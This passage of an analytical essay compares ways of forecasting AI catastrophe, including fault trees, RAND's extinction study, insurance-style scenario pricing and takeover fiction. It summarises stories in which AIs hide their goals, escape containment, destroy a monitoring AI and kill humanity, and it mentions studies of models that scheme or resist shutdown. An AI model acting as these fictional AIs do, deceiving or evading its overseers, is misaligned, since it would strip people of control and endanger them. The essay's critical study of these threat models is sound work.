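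The Plateau, one of the five scenarios, shows how the same events can lead to two different endings. Developers run out of high-quality text to train on, and AI agents learn to fool the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks. At the start of 2027, the leading company, FrontierAI, bets on a training run with five times the compute of any public model. The story branches on the result of that run. In one ending, the new system is only slightly better, AI shares collapse, and people settle into using cheaper, more modest tools. In the other, the run succeeds. A rival releases a comparable model for anyone to download, outsiders get past its safeguards by December 2027, and criminals use uncensored versions to attack retailers, logistics networks and local governments.

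Neither ending comes close to extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and a single catastrophe story would leave out futures like these. The fork is also useful because the ending depends on a training run whose result nobody in the story can predict. A government that wanted rules for open-weight models would therefore have to prepare them before knowing whether it needed them.

The Centre for Future Generations also gives each scenario a curve for training compute. Growth starts at 2.5-fold a year in The Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off, the fastest scenario, then slows. The curves make the stories easier to compare but don't test them, because the team chose the growth rates to fit the stories. By contrast, Romeo Dean based his growth rates for *AI 2027* largely on chip production.

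### Working backwards from the disaster

A fault tree maps the ways a system such as a reactor could fail. An engineer writes the failure at the top of a page, lists underneath it the events that could cause it, and then does the same for each of those events. An AND gate joins events that must all happen to cause the one above them, and an OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for AI. They worked from the literature of the time, much of which was about a "seed AI", a system that improves its own software or hardware, or builds smarter successors, until the result is superintelligent. In the top three layers of their tree, a catastrophe happens if both of these are true:

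- A superintelligence gains a decisive advantage over humanity. For this,
  - it must be possible for a self-improving AI to become superintelligent,
  - somebody must build a seed AI, and
  - containment must fail.
- The superintelligence acts unsafely. For this,
  - human attempts to give it safe goals must fail,
  - it must not make its own goals safe, and
  - nothing must deter it from doing harm.

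All six conditions have to hold, so preventing any one of them would prevent this kind of catastrophe. Preventing one input to an OR gate isn't enough, because any of the others can still satisfy it. For instance, several projects could build a seed AI, and stopping one achieves little if another succeeds.

Barrett and Baum also drew arrows from possible safeguards to the events they might influence. Review boards could steer researchers away from dangerous projects, and designers could confine an AI so that it only answers questions. The other safeguards are more safety research, technology that helps humans keep up with AI, and AIs that restrain other AIs. People can use the diagram to find places to intervene and early events to watch for. Barrett and Baum left out probabilities because they thought many were highly uncertain and would need much more research to estimate properly.

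Choosing which outcome to put at the top of the model is a judgement that affects everything below it. The model assumes that losing control to a superintelligence isn't a catastrophe in itself, though its creators call this assumption contestable. If loss of control does count as a catastrophe, the first three conditions would be enough to cause one. The three conditions about the AI's behaviour would no longer matter, so giving the AI safe goals couldn't prevent the disaster.

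A fault tree also covers only the kind of disaster its designers had in mind. This one leaves out a criminal who uses an obedient AI to do terrible harm, because that wouldn't require an AI to take off or escape containment. The tree is also dated. In *AI 2027*, AI systems still improve their successors, but they do it inside a large company with hundreds of thousands of chips, under a committee that could vote to stop them. A tree based on that story would need branches for the company and the government as well as for the AI.

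Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, cover more kinds of disaster, including those caused by misaligned AI, people who misuse AI, careless organisations, and developers who cut corners to stay ahead. In what they call failure-mode analysis, they break a claim about catastrophe into steps and ask for a separate argument for each: how the harm starts, why it spreads, why the barriers against it fail, and why nobody can recover afterwards. Engineers who use a standard version of this method score each possible failure, for example by how often it occurs and how easily someone would detect it. Sienicki and Sienicki give no scores and no probability of extinction.

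Suppose a company discovers that its model has been sabotaging safety tests. That would be good evidence about how a catastrophe might start, but no evidence that the model could do serious damage outside the company, that nobody could shut it down, or that survivors couldn't rebuild. People alarmed by the discovery may feel that it supports the whole story, and Sienicki and Sienicki want to prevent that inference.

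What counts as permanent depends on the outcome. Anyone who argues that humanity would go extinct has to explain why everyone would die, including people in remote places who depend little on modern infrastructure. Anyone who argues that civilisation would collapse for good has to explain why the survivors could never restore enough of what they had lost. Humanity might also lose control without any disaster, as institutions hand over one decision after another to AI systems. Anyone who argues that this loss would be permanent has to show that people could never take those decisions back.

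Sienicki and Sienicki keep track of this last possibility with a formula. The probability of a permanent catastrophe is

P(disaster) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent loss without a disaster)

where a disaster is a civilisation-scale one, and Q is the probability that humanity avoids every permanent outcome once it has happened. To take some invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance of a disaster and a 90% chance of avoiding permanent loss if it comes. That gives 10% × 10%, or 1%. If there is also a 3% chance that humans gradually and permanently lose control with no disaster at all, the total is 4%, and three quarters of it comes from a route that most catastrophe stories leave out.

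These demands help locate disagreements. Two people who agree that AI might start a disaster can discover that they differ only about recovery. But nobody can observe an irreversible collapse in advance, so the case for the last step will always rest heavily on theory. A missing argument also doesn't make a step unlikely, since it may only mean that nobody has studied it.

### Checking whether it is physically possible

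At RAND, an engineer, a mathematician and the physical scientist Michael Vermeer studied the hardest of these claims, that AI could kill everyone. Vermeer describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. In trying to disprove it, they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they didn't count disasters that left survivors.

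The first of the three threats they examined was nuclear war. They concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would most likely survive the explosions, the fallout and the cold that followed.

Pathogens worried the team more. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Vermeer nevertheless calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle he sees is that an AI would also have to reach communities that isolated themselves. The RAND report, however, left the question undetermined and did not rule out extinction, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

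The RAND team's third case was climate change. It concluded that ordinary warming wouldn't kill everyone, even if AI sped it up, because people could move, if necessary to the poles. But it judged that deliberate geoengineering on a large enough scale could in principle leave nowhere on Earth to live. The Sociable reports that RAND treated this possibility as potentially falsifying its hypothesis.

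The findings therefore did not fully support the team's initial scepticism, although Vermeer stresses how difficult it would be for an AI to cause human extinction. The team concluded that an AI would have to do four things: adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the physical systems involved, persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing, and keep going after human society had collapsed. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that could do all four, perhaps by accident.

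The great advantage of this method is that physical limits apply to any AI, however intelligent. An AI can't fire warheads that don't exist, for example. The results are also useful to people who disagree about AI. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons and better pandemic monitoring, which would also make sense if the danger came from humans.

Researchers use judgement mainly when they choose which cases to study. The Existential Risk Observatory points out in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that a superintelligence would have no reason to limit itself to the three methods RAND had thought of. This is a fair objection to the reassuring part of RAND's result, because ruling out three scenarios, or even thirty, would not prove the hypothesis, although one good scenario would be enough to refute it.

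The group also objects that conquerors rarely kill everyone. The Netherlands had nine million people in 1940 and surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 of them in Rotterdam, or about one in 8,000. An AI that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed. A commenter replied that RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction, and wanted to see a concrete strategy that the three cases had missed.

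The Rotterdam comparison assumes a lot, since the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and an AI would first need something equivalent. But the distinction between killing everyone and taking control is still important. RAND's calculations concern extinction. They don't establish how much force or persuasion an AI would need to take over from humans permanently, which depends little on how many people could survive a nuclear winter.

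### Pricing events that have never happened

Vermeer's team doubted that estimates of the probability of extinction were of much use to policymakers. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) do want probabilities, and they propose getting them from insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks. A separate group would first write detailed accounts of catastrophes that AI might cause. The underwriters would then estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do.

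The idea comes from American terrorism insurance. The US government requires insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One exercise described a car bomb that spreads radioactive material through Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023. It gave the street corner, the wind direction and the neighbourhoods the material would reach. The insurers had to estimate property damage, the cost of interrupted business and medical claims from workers in the area. With that much detail, a company can check which policies it would have to pay out on.

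The exercise is mainly about the size of the losses, however, and Carpenter and colleagues also need to know how often such an event might occur. For AI, frequency is much harder to estimate than losses. An insurer that knows what it has insured in central Atlanta can work out what a bomb there would cost, but its records don't help it estimate how many people are planning to build one.

Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into three classes: those people have observed, those people have imagined but that haven't happened, and those nobody has thought of. An event can move from unimagined to imagined to observed, but they assume it never moves back, since people keep a record of what they have imagined or seen. Each new scenario therefore shrinks the unimagined class by one. Nobody can estimate what remains in it, and they warn that a team with a long list of scenarios may come to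 underestimate what it has missed.

To add up the losses, they use a standard model from insurance called a compound Poisson process:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t) = ΣZᵢ

Here X(t) is the total loss up to time t, N(t) is the number of catastrophes by then, and Zᵢ is the loss from the i-th catastrophe. Both the number of catastrophes and the size of each loss are random. In the simplest version, catastrophes occur independently at an average rate of λ a year, and the average loss from each is ξ. The expected loss over t years is λ × ξ × t.

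An analyst who relies on history estimates the rate λ by dividing the number of past events by the number of years on record. Anything that has never happened gets a rate of zero, however bad it would be. Carpenter and colleagues call this mistake the Lucretius problem, the writer Nassim Taleb's term for the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst thing that has already happened.

An example makes the size of the gap clearer. All of its numbers are invented:

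| Event | Class | Rate per year | Average loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attack on a large company | observed four times in ten years | 0.4 | $0.5 billion | $0.2 billion |
| AI-caused failure of a national power grid | imagined | 0.01 | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| War started by a faulty AI system | imagined | 0.001 | $2 trillion | $2 billion |
| Total | | | | $3.2 billion |

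Based on the historical record alone, the expected loss is $0.2 billion a year, a sixteenth of the total. Ten years without either the grid failure or the war would also be little reassurance, because there is about a 90% chance of such a decade even if the underwriters' rates are right.

Real analysts can notice some imagined risks anyway, so Carpenter and colleagues give them a probability π of noticing each one. For each risk, the analysts' estimate then falls short by an average of (1 − π) × λ × ξ. If π is 25% for both imagined events in the example, the estimate rises on average to $0.95 billion, which is still $2.25 billion too low. The estimate also understates how much losses could vary from year to year. Carpenter and colleagues expect writing scenarios to help most early on, because other analysts may gradually notice the same dangers without a formal programme.

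But the shortfall is measured against the underwriters' estimates, which could be wrong. If they estimate that the war would happen once in 10,000 years instead of once in 1,000, its expected loss falls to $0.2 billion a year and the total to $1.4 billion, and no one could tell from ten years of records which figure is better. Carpenter and colleagues include errors in the loss estimates in their model, but they assume that the errors average out to zero. This is reasonable if some underwriters guess too high and others too low, but not if they have all read the same alarming scenarios or all believe that AI is ordinary software.

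The division of labour is meant especially to limit the effect of alarm. Someone who has spent weeks working out how a disaster could happen may start to find it likely, but an underwriter can read the account sceptically and give it a rate close to zero. Carpenter and colleagues also consider anxious underwriters, whose inflated estimates could push the total past the point at which a regulator would ban or delay AI. This is more likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to balance them.

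The level of detail in a scenario creates another difficulty. A bomb on a particular corner at 11 a.m. on a particular day is almost impossible, and nobody would buy insurance against exactly that. The scenario stands for a group of similar attacks, so the underwriters have to decide which group they are setting a rate for. The rate for "a radioactive bomb in Atlanta" will be much lower than the rate for "a radioactive bomb in any American city". The same problem would arise with AI, where people have had much less practice at grouping disasters.

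Besides their use in pricing, the scenarios can help a government or a company see where it might step in, so Carpenter and colleagues want each to include at least one decision that could have prevented the outcome. After each round, the organisation running the process publishes the scenario and the estimates, and starts another round if it expects the benefit to exceed the cost. Publication would need some care, because a detailed account of an attack with a biological weapon could help someone carry it out. Sienicki and Sienicki leave such detail out of their own analysis for this reason.

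So far this is a proposal with a mathematical model, and the model can't show whether underwriters would estimate risks from AI well. Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to find out whether the process is useful is to try it.

European regulators already expect developers to do part of this work. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, has a Safety and Security chapter for companies that make the most advanced models. Signatories agree to develop scenarios for each systemic risk they identify (roughly, a risk of very large-scale harm) and to estimate the probability and severity of that harm. They decide how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed to make them. Because each company produces both the scenarios and the estimates, it has some reason to write mild scenarios or to give serious ones a low probability. A separate group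 of underwriters would have less to gain from either.

### What a single story still does better

Compared with *AI 2027*, all of these methods make it easier to disagree with one part and keep the rest. A reader who thinks containment would hold can find that condition in Barrett and Baum's tree and see what follows. In a long narrative, the same reader has to guess which later events would still happen. Contrasting scenarios also make readers less likely to mistake one future for the only possible one. Readers can judge how seriously to take a story from an underwriter's estimate, but not from how detailed the story is.

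The main things these methods leave out are timing and people's reactions. A fault tree can include a containment failure but doesn't show when it happens, and in *AI 2027* a few months decide whether a rival catches up before OpenBrain can make its AI safe. Nine yes-or-no questions would not have led anyone to Kokotajlo's observation that companies that fall behind have a reason to call for regulation. Two of the methods also depend on stories. The Centre for Future Generations turned its combinations into year-by-year narratives, and underwriters need a description of a disaster before they can price it.

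A story with dates is also easier to prove wrong than a tree without probabilities or ten endings without likelihoods. Underwriters do give rates, which others could in principle check against what happens, but this would take centuries for a war that they expect once in a thousand years. It would be more practical to have the same underwriters estimate the rates of smaller AI incidents, which happen often enough to be counted, and check those estimates first.

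## What can fiction do, and where does it mislead?

Far more people have seen a film in which AI turns on its makers than will ever see a fault tree for AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned about superintelligence for about two decades, found this a nuisance because more than half the time, the first thing he heard when he brought up advanced AI was *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) explains why he refused to start from these stories. He had already used the phrase in a 2003 talk, according to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence* by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461.

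### Why a film isn't evidence

An author has to settle every question that the plot depends on, even if the characters don't know the answer. A forecaster who doesn't know which weapon would stop an alien can assign probabilities to several. To show why a novelist can't do the same, Yudkowsky describes a hero who creeps into a spaceship holding an object that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%.

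Authors also pick events for their excitement. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone last saw a film about humanity suddenly going extinct, with no warning and no successor. Bostrom thought this might be much more likely than heroes fighting off an army of robots, but that it wouldn't be much fun to watch.

Films can mislead audiences who don't quite believe them, because people still use them in their reasoning. Yudkowsky points out that people who had watched the *Terminator* films didn't hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the films' nuclear war. But when he asks people to suppose that someone builds a very smart AI, some treat the film as a historical case. They ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had happened on another planet much like Earth.

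Yudkowsky once treated fiction as evidence himself. Someone had argued that the novelist Vernor Vinge didn't expect brain implants to add much to intelligence, because the most advanced character in one of his books didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was making excuses for a fictional character.

*The Terminator* has all of these problems. In the films, a military AI called Skynet becomes self-aware, starts a nuclear war almost at once and sends armed robots after the survivors, who fight back. Researchers disagree about whether a catastrophe would involve a single AI, a military system or such a sudden attack. The humans can fight back because a film needs heroes. A viewer who begins with Skynet will probably ask who would win the war, and may never ask whether an AI would need to fight one. The robots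 are also a distraction. Avin describes a pressure on storytellers, strongest in film, to give AI a body, which draws attention away from algorithms and computer networks. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the AIs do nearly all their plotting inside data centres.

Yudkowsky uses bits of evidence to explain the problem with starting from a film. One bit halves the number of possibilities. If AI could turn out in 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) equally likely ways, 98 bits would reduce these to four, and two more would leave one. Nearly all the evidence is needed to get down to the last four. Somebody who opens by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has put one film on that shortlist without any of this evidence. The numbers are only an illustration, but the reasoning explains why the question can mislead even if everyone agrees that the answer is no, and why refuting *The Terminator* does so little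 to show that AI is safe.

The argument leaves fiction some value as evidence, though much less than an observation has. Yudkowsky would accept the statement that Vinge chose to portray the character as weak, for reasons that may or may not have reflected his best forecast. That treats the novel as one thoughtful person's possible opinion. Part of the argument also applies to scenario forecasts, since *AI 2027* also follows a single line of events, although readers can check its published reasoning separately from the plot.

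### What trends leave out

Trend extrapolation has the opposite weakness. It handles uncertainty about numbers well, but it assumes that current trends will continue. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes this criticism of scenarios of gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose control to AI little by little. It argues that these scenarios extend current trends and assume people will keep thinking and wanting much the same things as they do now.

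The paper distinguishes nomothetic approaches to studying social change, which look for general laws and measurable trends, from idiographic ones, which look at what is unique to one society or even one person. An idiographic approach therefore leaves room for a trend that reverses or a single disaster that permanently changes a society. The paper uses this distinction to search for social mechanisms that could lead history down different paths. It doesn't argue for fiction, but novelists are used to working idiographically, because a plot is usually about a few particular people and a moment of change.

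In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues argue that science fiction has shown "predictive value for discontinuous change", and give cyberspace, ubiquitous social media and the attention economy as examples. They cite no source for the claim, and three successes picked out afterwards prove little unless someone also counts the failures. They also suggest, more modestly, that stories can give decision-makers a feel for possibilities that are hard to capture in quantitative models. This is easier to accept, because a story can do that without being a good prediction.

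Stories are also good at showing how people might respond to a technology. Unlike a chart of how realistic fake videos are becoming, a story can explore what a candidate might do if one appeared the night before an election, and whether voters would then stop believing genuine videos. Kieslich and colleagues cite an earlier project in which Diakopoulos and Johnson wrote scenarios about how deepfakes might affect the 2020 US presidential election. Kokotajlo's question about what chatbots would say about their feelings also came from writing a scenario.

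Avin thinks fiction may well offer the richest and most diverse exploration of AI futures, but most of the attention goes to a few popular works. He borrows the biologist Drew Endy's phrase "the half pipe of doom" for the habit of looking only at the utopian and dystopian extremes. He therefore suggests assessing the stories as a whole and asking which ones undeservedly dominate people's imagination. He sees this as a job for humanities scholars. They should be good at it, since literary critics routinely ask why an author made something happen, a question people forget when they treat Skynet as a precedent.

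Some fiction lets the audience take part. In the video game *Universal Paperclips*, the player acts out a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It illustrates the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system can be extremely intelligent and still have almost any goal, including a ridiculous one. An add-on to the strategy game *Civilization V* lets a player win by building a superintelligence, at the risk of building an unsafe one that causes a catastrophe. Players can try different choices, which a novel doesn't allow, but the designer decided in advance what each choice leads to, so the outcomes show what the designer believes about AI.

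Role-play depends less on one person's beliefs, because the other participants decide how to respond. Avin concluded that the world had too many AI stories and too few realistic role-plays built on data and expert advice, and this led directly to *Intelligence Rising*, a role-play about the future of AI. He warns that role-playing games made for hobbyists may have the same faults as other fiction. Even in a serious role-play, as in the *AI 2027* team's tabletop exercises, players' choices are poor evidence of what real leaders would do.

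### Three stories by people who fear AI

Three recent stories are by writers who know the technical arguments well and, unlike most science fiction writers, are trying to warn readers about a particular danger.

Gwern Branwen, a writer who follows AI research closely, first posted *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* in 2022 as a reply in an online discussion. The title refers to Clippy, the talking paperclip in old versions of Microsoft Office. The story depicts a hard takeoff, in which an AI goes from unremarkable to unstoppable within hours or days. Branwen says he wants it to stretch readers' imaginations and make the machine learning of 2022 look unfamiliar, while using only known kinds of neural network and known effects of scale.

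In one story, a researcher at a company called MoogleBook starts an overnight experiment to satisfy a reviewer, keeping it just small enough to avoid reporting it. The experiment evolves an AI called HQU, which learns by collecting rewards on thousands of tasks. One of its training texts is a dialogue about an evil AI named Clippy. HQU notices that Clippy's situation matches its own and assigns a 0.001% probability to being Clippy. Clippy's reward for taking over the world would be so large that even this small chance makes HQU start leaning towards what Clippy would do. HQU then takes its own behaviour as further evidence that it is Clippy, and the probability rises past 0.1%.

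The AI then breaks into a badly written website and copies itself out. It steals several hundred million dollars in cryptocurrency, rents computers, finds a flaw in the Linux operating system and spreads to a billion devices. It turns security researchers against each other online, and it uses hijacked drones to destroy a heavily supervised government AI that has noticed what is going on. Within a month it has nanomachines, and the world's remaining nuclear missiles are in the air.

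Many of the ingredients are real. Branwen also published a version with an annotated bibliography, and the story draws on research into scaling, reinforcement learning and systems that learn how to learn. He even does some sums. Clippy can spare half a billion devices for a week, whereas HQU ran for a day on 4,096 chips, each worth about eight ordinary devices:

500,000,000 × 7 ÷ (4,096 × 8) ≈ 107,000

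This is the roughly 100,000-fold increase in computing he gives in the text. MoogleBook, HQU, the reporting rules and the Linux flaw are invented.

The references support the separate steps much better than they support the sequence. HQU has to improve suddenly while nobody is watching, its training has to include live websites, and 50 terabytes of data have to leave the building without setting off an alarm. The takeover also depends on a discovery that nobody has made. Branwen points out that a model as large as Clippy's successor would normally take far too long to train on a billion scattered devices, so he has Clippy invent a method that finishes decades of training in days. This is hard to reconcile with a promise to use only known effects.

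He is more candid about HQU's sudden improvement. The narrator lists half a dozen possible causes, such as one lucky line of code, a faulty chip, or a clever design that humans tried thirty years ago and abandoned, and doesn't choose between them. So an author can admit not knowing the cause, but the plot still requires the improvement to happen.

HQU also makes the mistake Yudkowsky warned about. It reads a story about an AI called Clippy, reasons that fiction often predicts the real world, and treats Clippy as a precedent for itself.

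Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* in February 2025. In the story, a company called OpenEye trains an AI named U3, which takes over more and more of the company's research while hiding its real goals. Copies of U3 escape, help cause a war between the United States and China, and release engineered organisms that kill most people. The story starts from a practice companies already used, training AI agents by rewarding them for completing tasks. Clymer invented the company, the model, the war and the organisms.

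Clymer describes the story as his worst nightmare and says it isn't a prediction. He doesn't expect AI to advance this fast or be this hard to control, and he hopes some foresight will keep the story fictional. The story looks like a scenario forecast and has a deadline in its title, but because he didn't intend it as a prediction, it will not have failed if early 2027 passes without a catastrophe.

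The third story fills the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a company called Galvanic finishes training an advanced reasoning model named Sable. Sable reasons in numbers instead of words, which *AI 2027* calls neuralese, and Galvanic sets it to work on a large collection of mathematics problems. Sable ends up killing humanity with an engineered cancer that spreads as a pandemic in several waves.

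In a part of their book titled "One Extinction Scenario", Yudkowsky and Soares present the Sable story as one example of how extinction could happen, and say that nobody can know the details in advance. Eighteen years earlier, Yudkowsky had explained why one detailed story makes a bad starting point. Using the story is consistent with that view if readers take it as an illustration of arguments made elsewhere in the book, but those arguments then have to be convincing without it.

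AI in Context, a video channel run by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, retold the Sable story in a 40-minute video and published a list of its changes, which gives some idea of which parts of the story are essential. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that Yudkowsky and Soares had given Sable several abilities, such as reasoning in numbers, that the most powerful models of the time lacked but could plausibly gain within a few years. The video made Sable more like existing systems and cut or simplified several plot points, including the waves of the pandemic. The ending stayed the same, so the changed details were probably there for the drama.

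The page for 80,000 Hours' video *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists research on the video's themes, including studies of models that resist being shut down, scheme, or pretend to share their developers' aims. These studies are better evidence than any story because researchers observed the behaviour. But they are evidence for only the first part of the plot, since an AI that resists shutdown in a test hasn't shown that it could escape, hide and design a disease.

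The same book contains a better answer to Yudkowsky's old objection. Scott Alexander describes it in his review for Astral Codex Ten. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a chatbot called Mink, trained to keep users chatting, and tell several versions of what it does once it is superintelligent:

| Version | What Mink turns out to want | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| No complications | delighted human users | it cages people and makes them chat all day |
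| One minor complication | artificial chat partners | it kills everyone and talks to AIs it has made |
| One modest complication | strange inputs that set off its sense of engagement | its artificial partners send it gibberish forever |
| One big complication | angry partners | it seeks out anger where its makers wanted happy users |

Changing one unknown at a time shows readers how little the training target helps them predict the result, which a single story can't do. But the set of versions isn't a fair sample of the possibilities, because the authors chose not to include one in which Mink turns out to want something harmless.

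### How reviewers judged Sable

Alexander calls the Sable chapters a specific "sci-fi story" and thinks they carry appropriate caveats. He helped write *AI 2027*, so he did not object to the form. Collier makes the sharpest comparison between the two in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk. She worries about superintelligence and describes herself as a rationalist, part of the movement that grew up around Yudkowsky's blog posts, but she found the book less coherent than his earlier writing.

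Collier's main complaint is that the book never defends the idea of a fast takeoff, in which AI jumps from below human ability to far above it on most intellectual tasks. The book gives the idea two sentences in its introduction, yet the Sable story depends heavily on it, as does the later claim that humanity gets only one real attempt at making a superintelligence safe. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of the review that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. Collier disagrees, because if AI improves gradually, researchers can learn from weaker systems before facing the dangerous ones.

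She contrasts this with *AI 2027*, which she also considers relatively extreme. In her reading, several competing AIs become more capable and more power-seeking over years, and humans get plenty of chances to catch them. The difference matters for policy. Yudkowsky and Soares want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international monitoring, at a time when the largest training runs used tens of thousands. Such a strict limit makes more sense if one AI can suddenly become too capable for any monitoring to work. If AI advances more slowly, studying current systems and watching them closely may be enough.

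Collier is right that the book should have argued for this assumption. Putting it in a story makes the omission worse, because readers who have watched Sable become superintelligent may feel that they already know how it happens. But she makes *AI 2027* sound gentler than it is. Its AIs also become superintelligent within months, so the two stories differ less in speed than in whether humans get a warning. In *AI 2027*, humans get a chance to stop the AIs only because researchers happen to catch one scheming.

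Collier thinks some elements of the Sable story sound plausible, but she is less patient with its "tiny molecular machines with the strength of diamond", an idea Yudkowsky has long favoured. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* calls the book's argument urgent but not well developed, links its parables to Yudkowsky's background in fan fiction, and notes drily that Sable's first targets are AI researchers. Transformer's *Book Review* says the book is not the universal wake-up call its reviewer had hoped for. Collier's objection is the one Yudkowsky and Soares most need to answer, because a disappointing book can still have a sound argument.

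### Whether stories change minds

In 2000, the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock published the best-known experiments on whether people who become absorbed in a story, a state they call transportation, come to believe what the story implies. In one story, a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Afterwards, readers answered questions about how absorbed they had been and about related beliefs, such as whether psychiatric patients should have less freedom.

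In the first experiment, with 97 people, the more absorbed readers held more beliefs that fitted the story. In the second, with 69, they also marked fewer passages as not ringing true. One possible explanation was that people who already agreed with a story found it easier to enjoy. The fourth experiment, with 258 people, addressed this by giving some readers instructions designed to keep them from becoming absorbed. Their beliefs moved less towards the story.

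Green and Brock also told some readers that a story was fact and others that it was fiction. The label generally made no difference to how absorbed people were or what they believed afterwards. Clymer says plainly that his story isn't a prediction, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that theirs is one example, but these disclaimers may have little effect on what readers believe. This is an inference from stories about other subjects, however, and "this is fiction" is a different warning from "I don't expect this to happen".

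In 2018, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published a survey of American attitudes to fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. People who had seen more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to the weapons, and the link was strongest among people who consumed the most science fiction. But respondents had chosen which films to watch, so the films may not have caused their opposition. Those who already distrusted armed machines may have been drawn to films about them, or some third trait may explain both.

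Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a different worry, that talk of AI catastrophe distracts the public from harms such as bias and misinformation. Their three preregistered survey experiments, published in 2025, had 10,800 participants. Participants read news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, dealt with its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them more throughout.

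The experiment used headlines rather than stories, and a survey taken just after reading shows little about what people will think a year later. But unlike the film survey, the experiment randomly assigned what people read, and a few lines of text changed some answers. All of this research measures whether people move towards a message. None of it suggests that accurate stories persuade better than inaccurate ones, and Green and Brock's result on false notes suggests that readers gripped by a story are less likely to notice its errors.

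### From the cinema to the White House

A story can also matter by reaching one powerful person. In the film *WarGames* (1983), a teenager connects his home computer to a military machine that simulates nuclear war, and nearly starts a real one. President Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David that June. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan described the plot at a meeting a few days later and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey reported back a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government computers and telecommunications.

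The directive is a public document, and a 1984 House committee report on a computer crime bill cited *WarGames* as a realistic picture of how a home computer could dial into other machines. The conversation with Vessey is less certain, because it comes from an account published more than thirty years later. We also can't know whether Reagan would have signed something similar anyway. Specialists had understood the weakness since the 1960s, when Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, wrote a paper about it.

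Ware had also advised the screenwriters, so the film brought an expert's warning to a president who was unlikely to read a technical paper. The warning was sound because of what Ware knew. The directive also dealt with spies and intruders. It did not address the most dramatic part of the plot, a computer that nearly starts a war by itself.

*The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, shows how a film's political influence can be exaggerated. Reagan saw it before its broadcast in November 1983 and wrote in his diary that it had left him greatly depressed, which is good evidence of his reaction. According to a popular anecdote, he later sent the director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram crediting the film with a part in his arms agreement with the Soviet Union, but Meyer has said that the telegram is a myth. In the diary entry, Reagan concluded that the United States needed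 a deterrent and that there must never be a nuclear war, but he had held both views before he saw the film.

The clearest case involving AI is *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is a rogue AI. President Joe Biden watched it at Camp David in 2023 and signed an executive order on AI that October. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. But Reed also said that Biden's advisers had been showing him what real AI systems could do, including making fake images of him and his dog.

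## How much does each added detail lower a scenario's probability?

A film can alarm a president without anyone working out how likely its plot is. The authors of a scenario forecast are making claims about the real future, so readers can reasonably ask how likely it is that everything in it happens. Probability theory sets a limit:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

The probability of a conjunction, the claim that A and B both happen, is P(A) times P(B given A), the probability of B if A happens. P(B given A) can't exceed 1, so the conjunction is never more probable than A alone. If there is a 30% chance that AI automates most AI research by 2030, and a 50% chance that the US government takes over the leading company if that happens, there is a 15% chance of both.

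How much a detail lowers a scenario's probability depends on how uncertain the detail is, given the rest of the story. In *AI 2027*, companies advertise an assistant in mid-2025 that can order a burrito on DoorDash. This lowered the scenario's probability very little, because OpenAI had already released a similar assistant. A detail with even odds halves the probability of the whole story. Smaller reductions also compound quickly. Ten steps with an 80% chance each have a combined probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and twenty steps at 90% each have a combined probability of about 12%.

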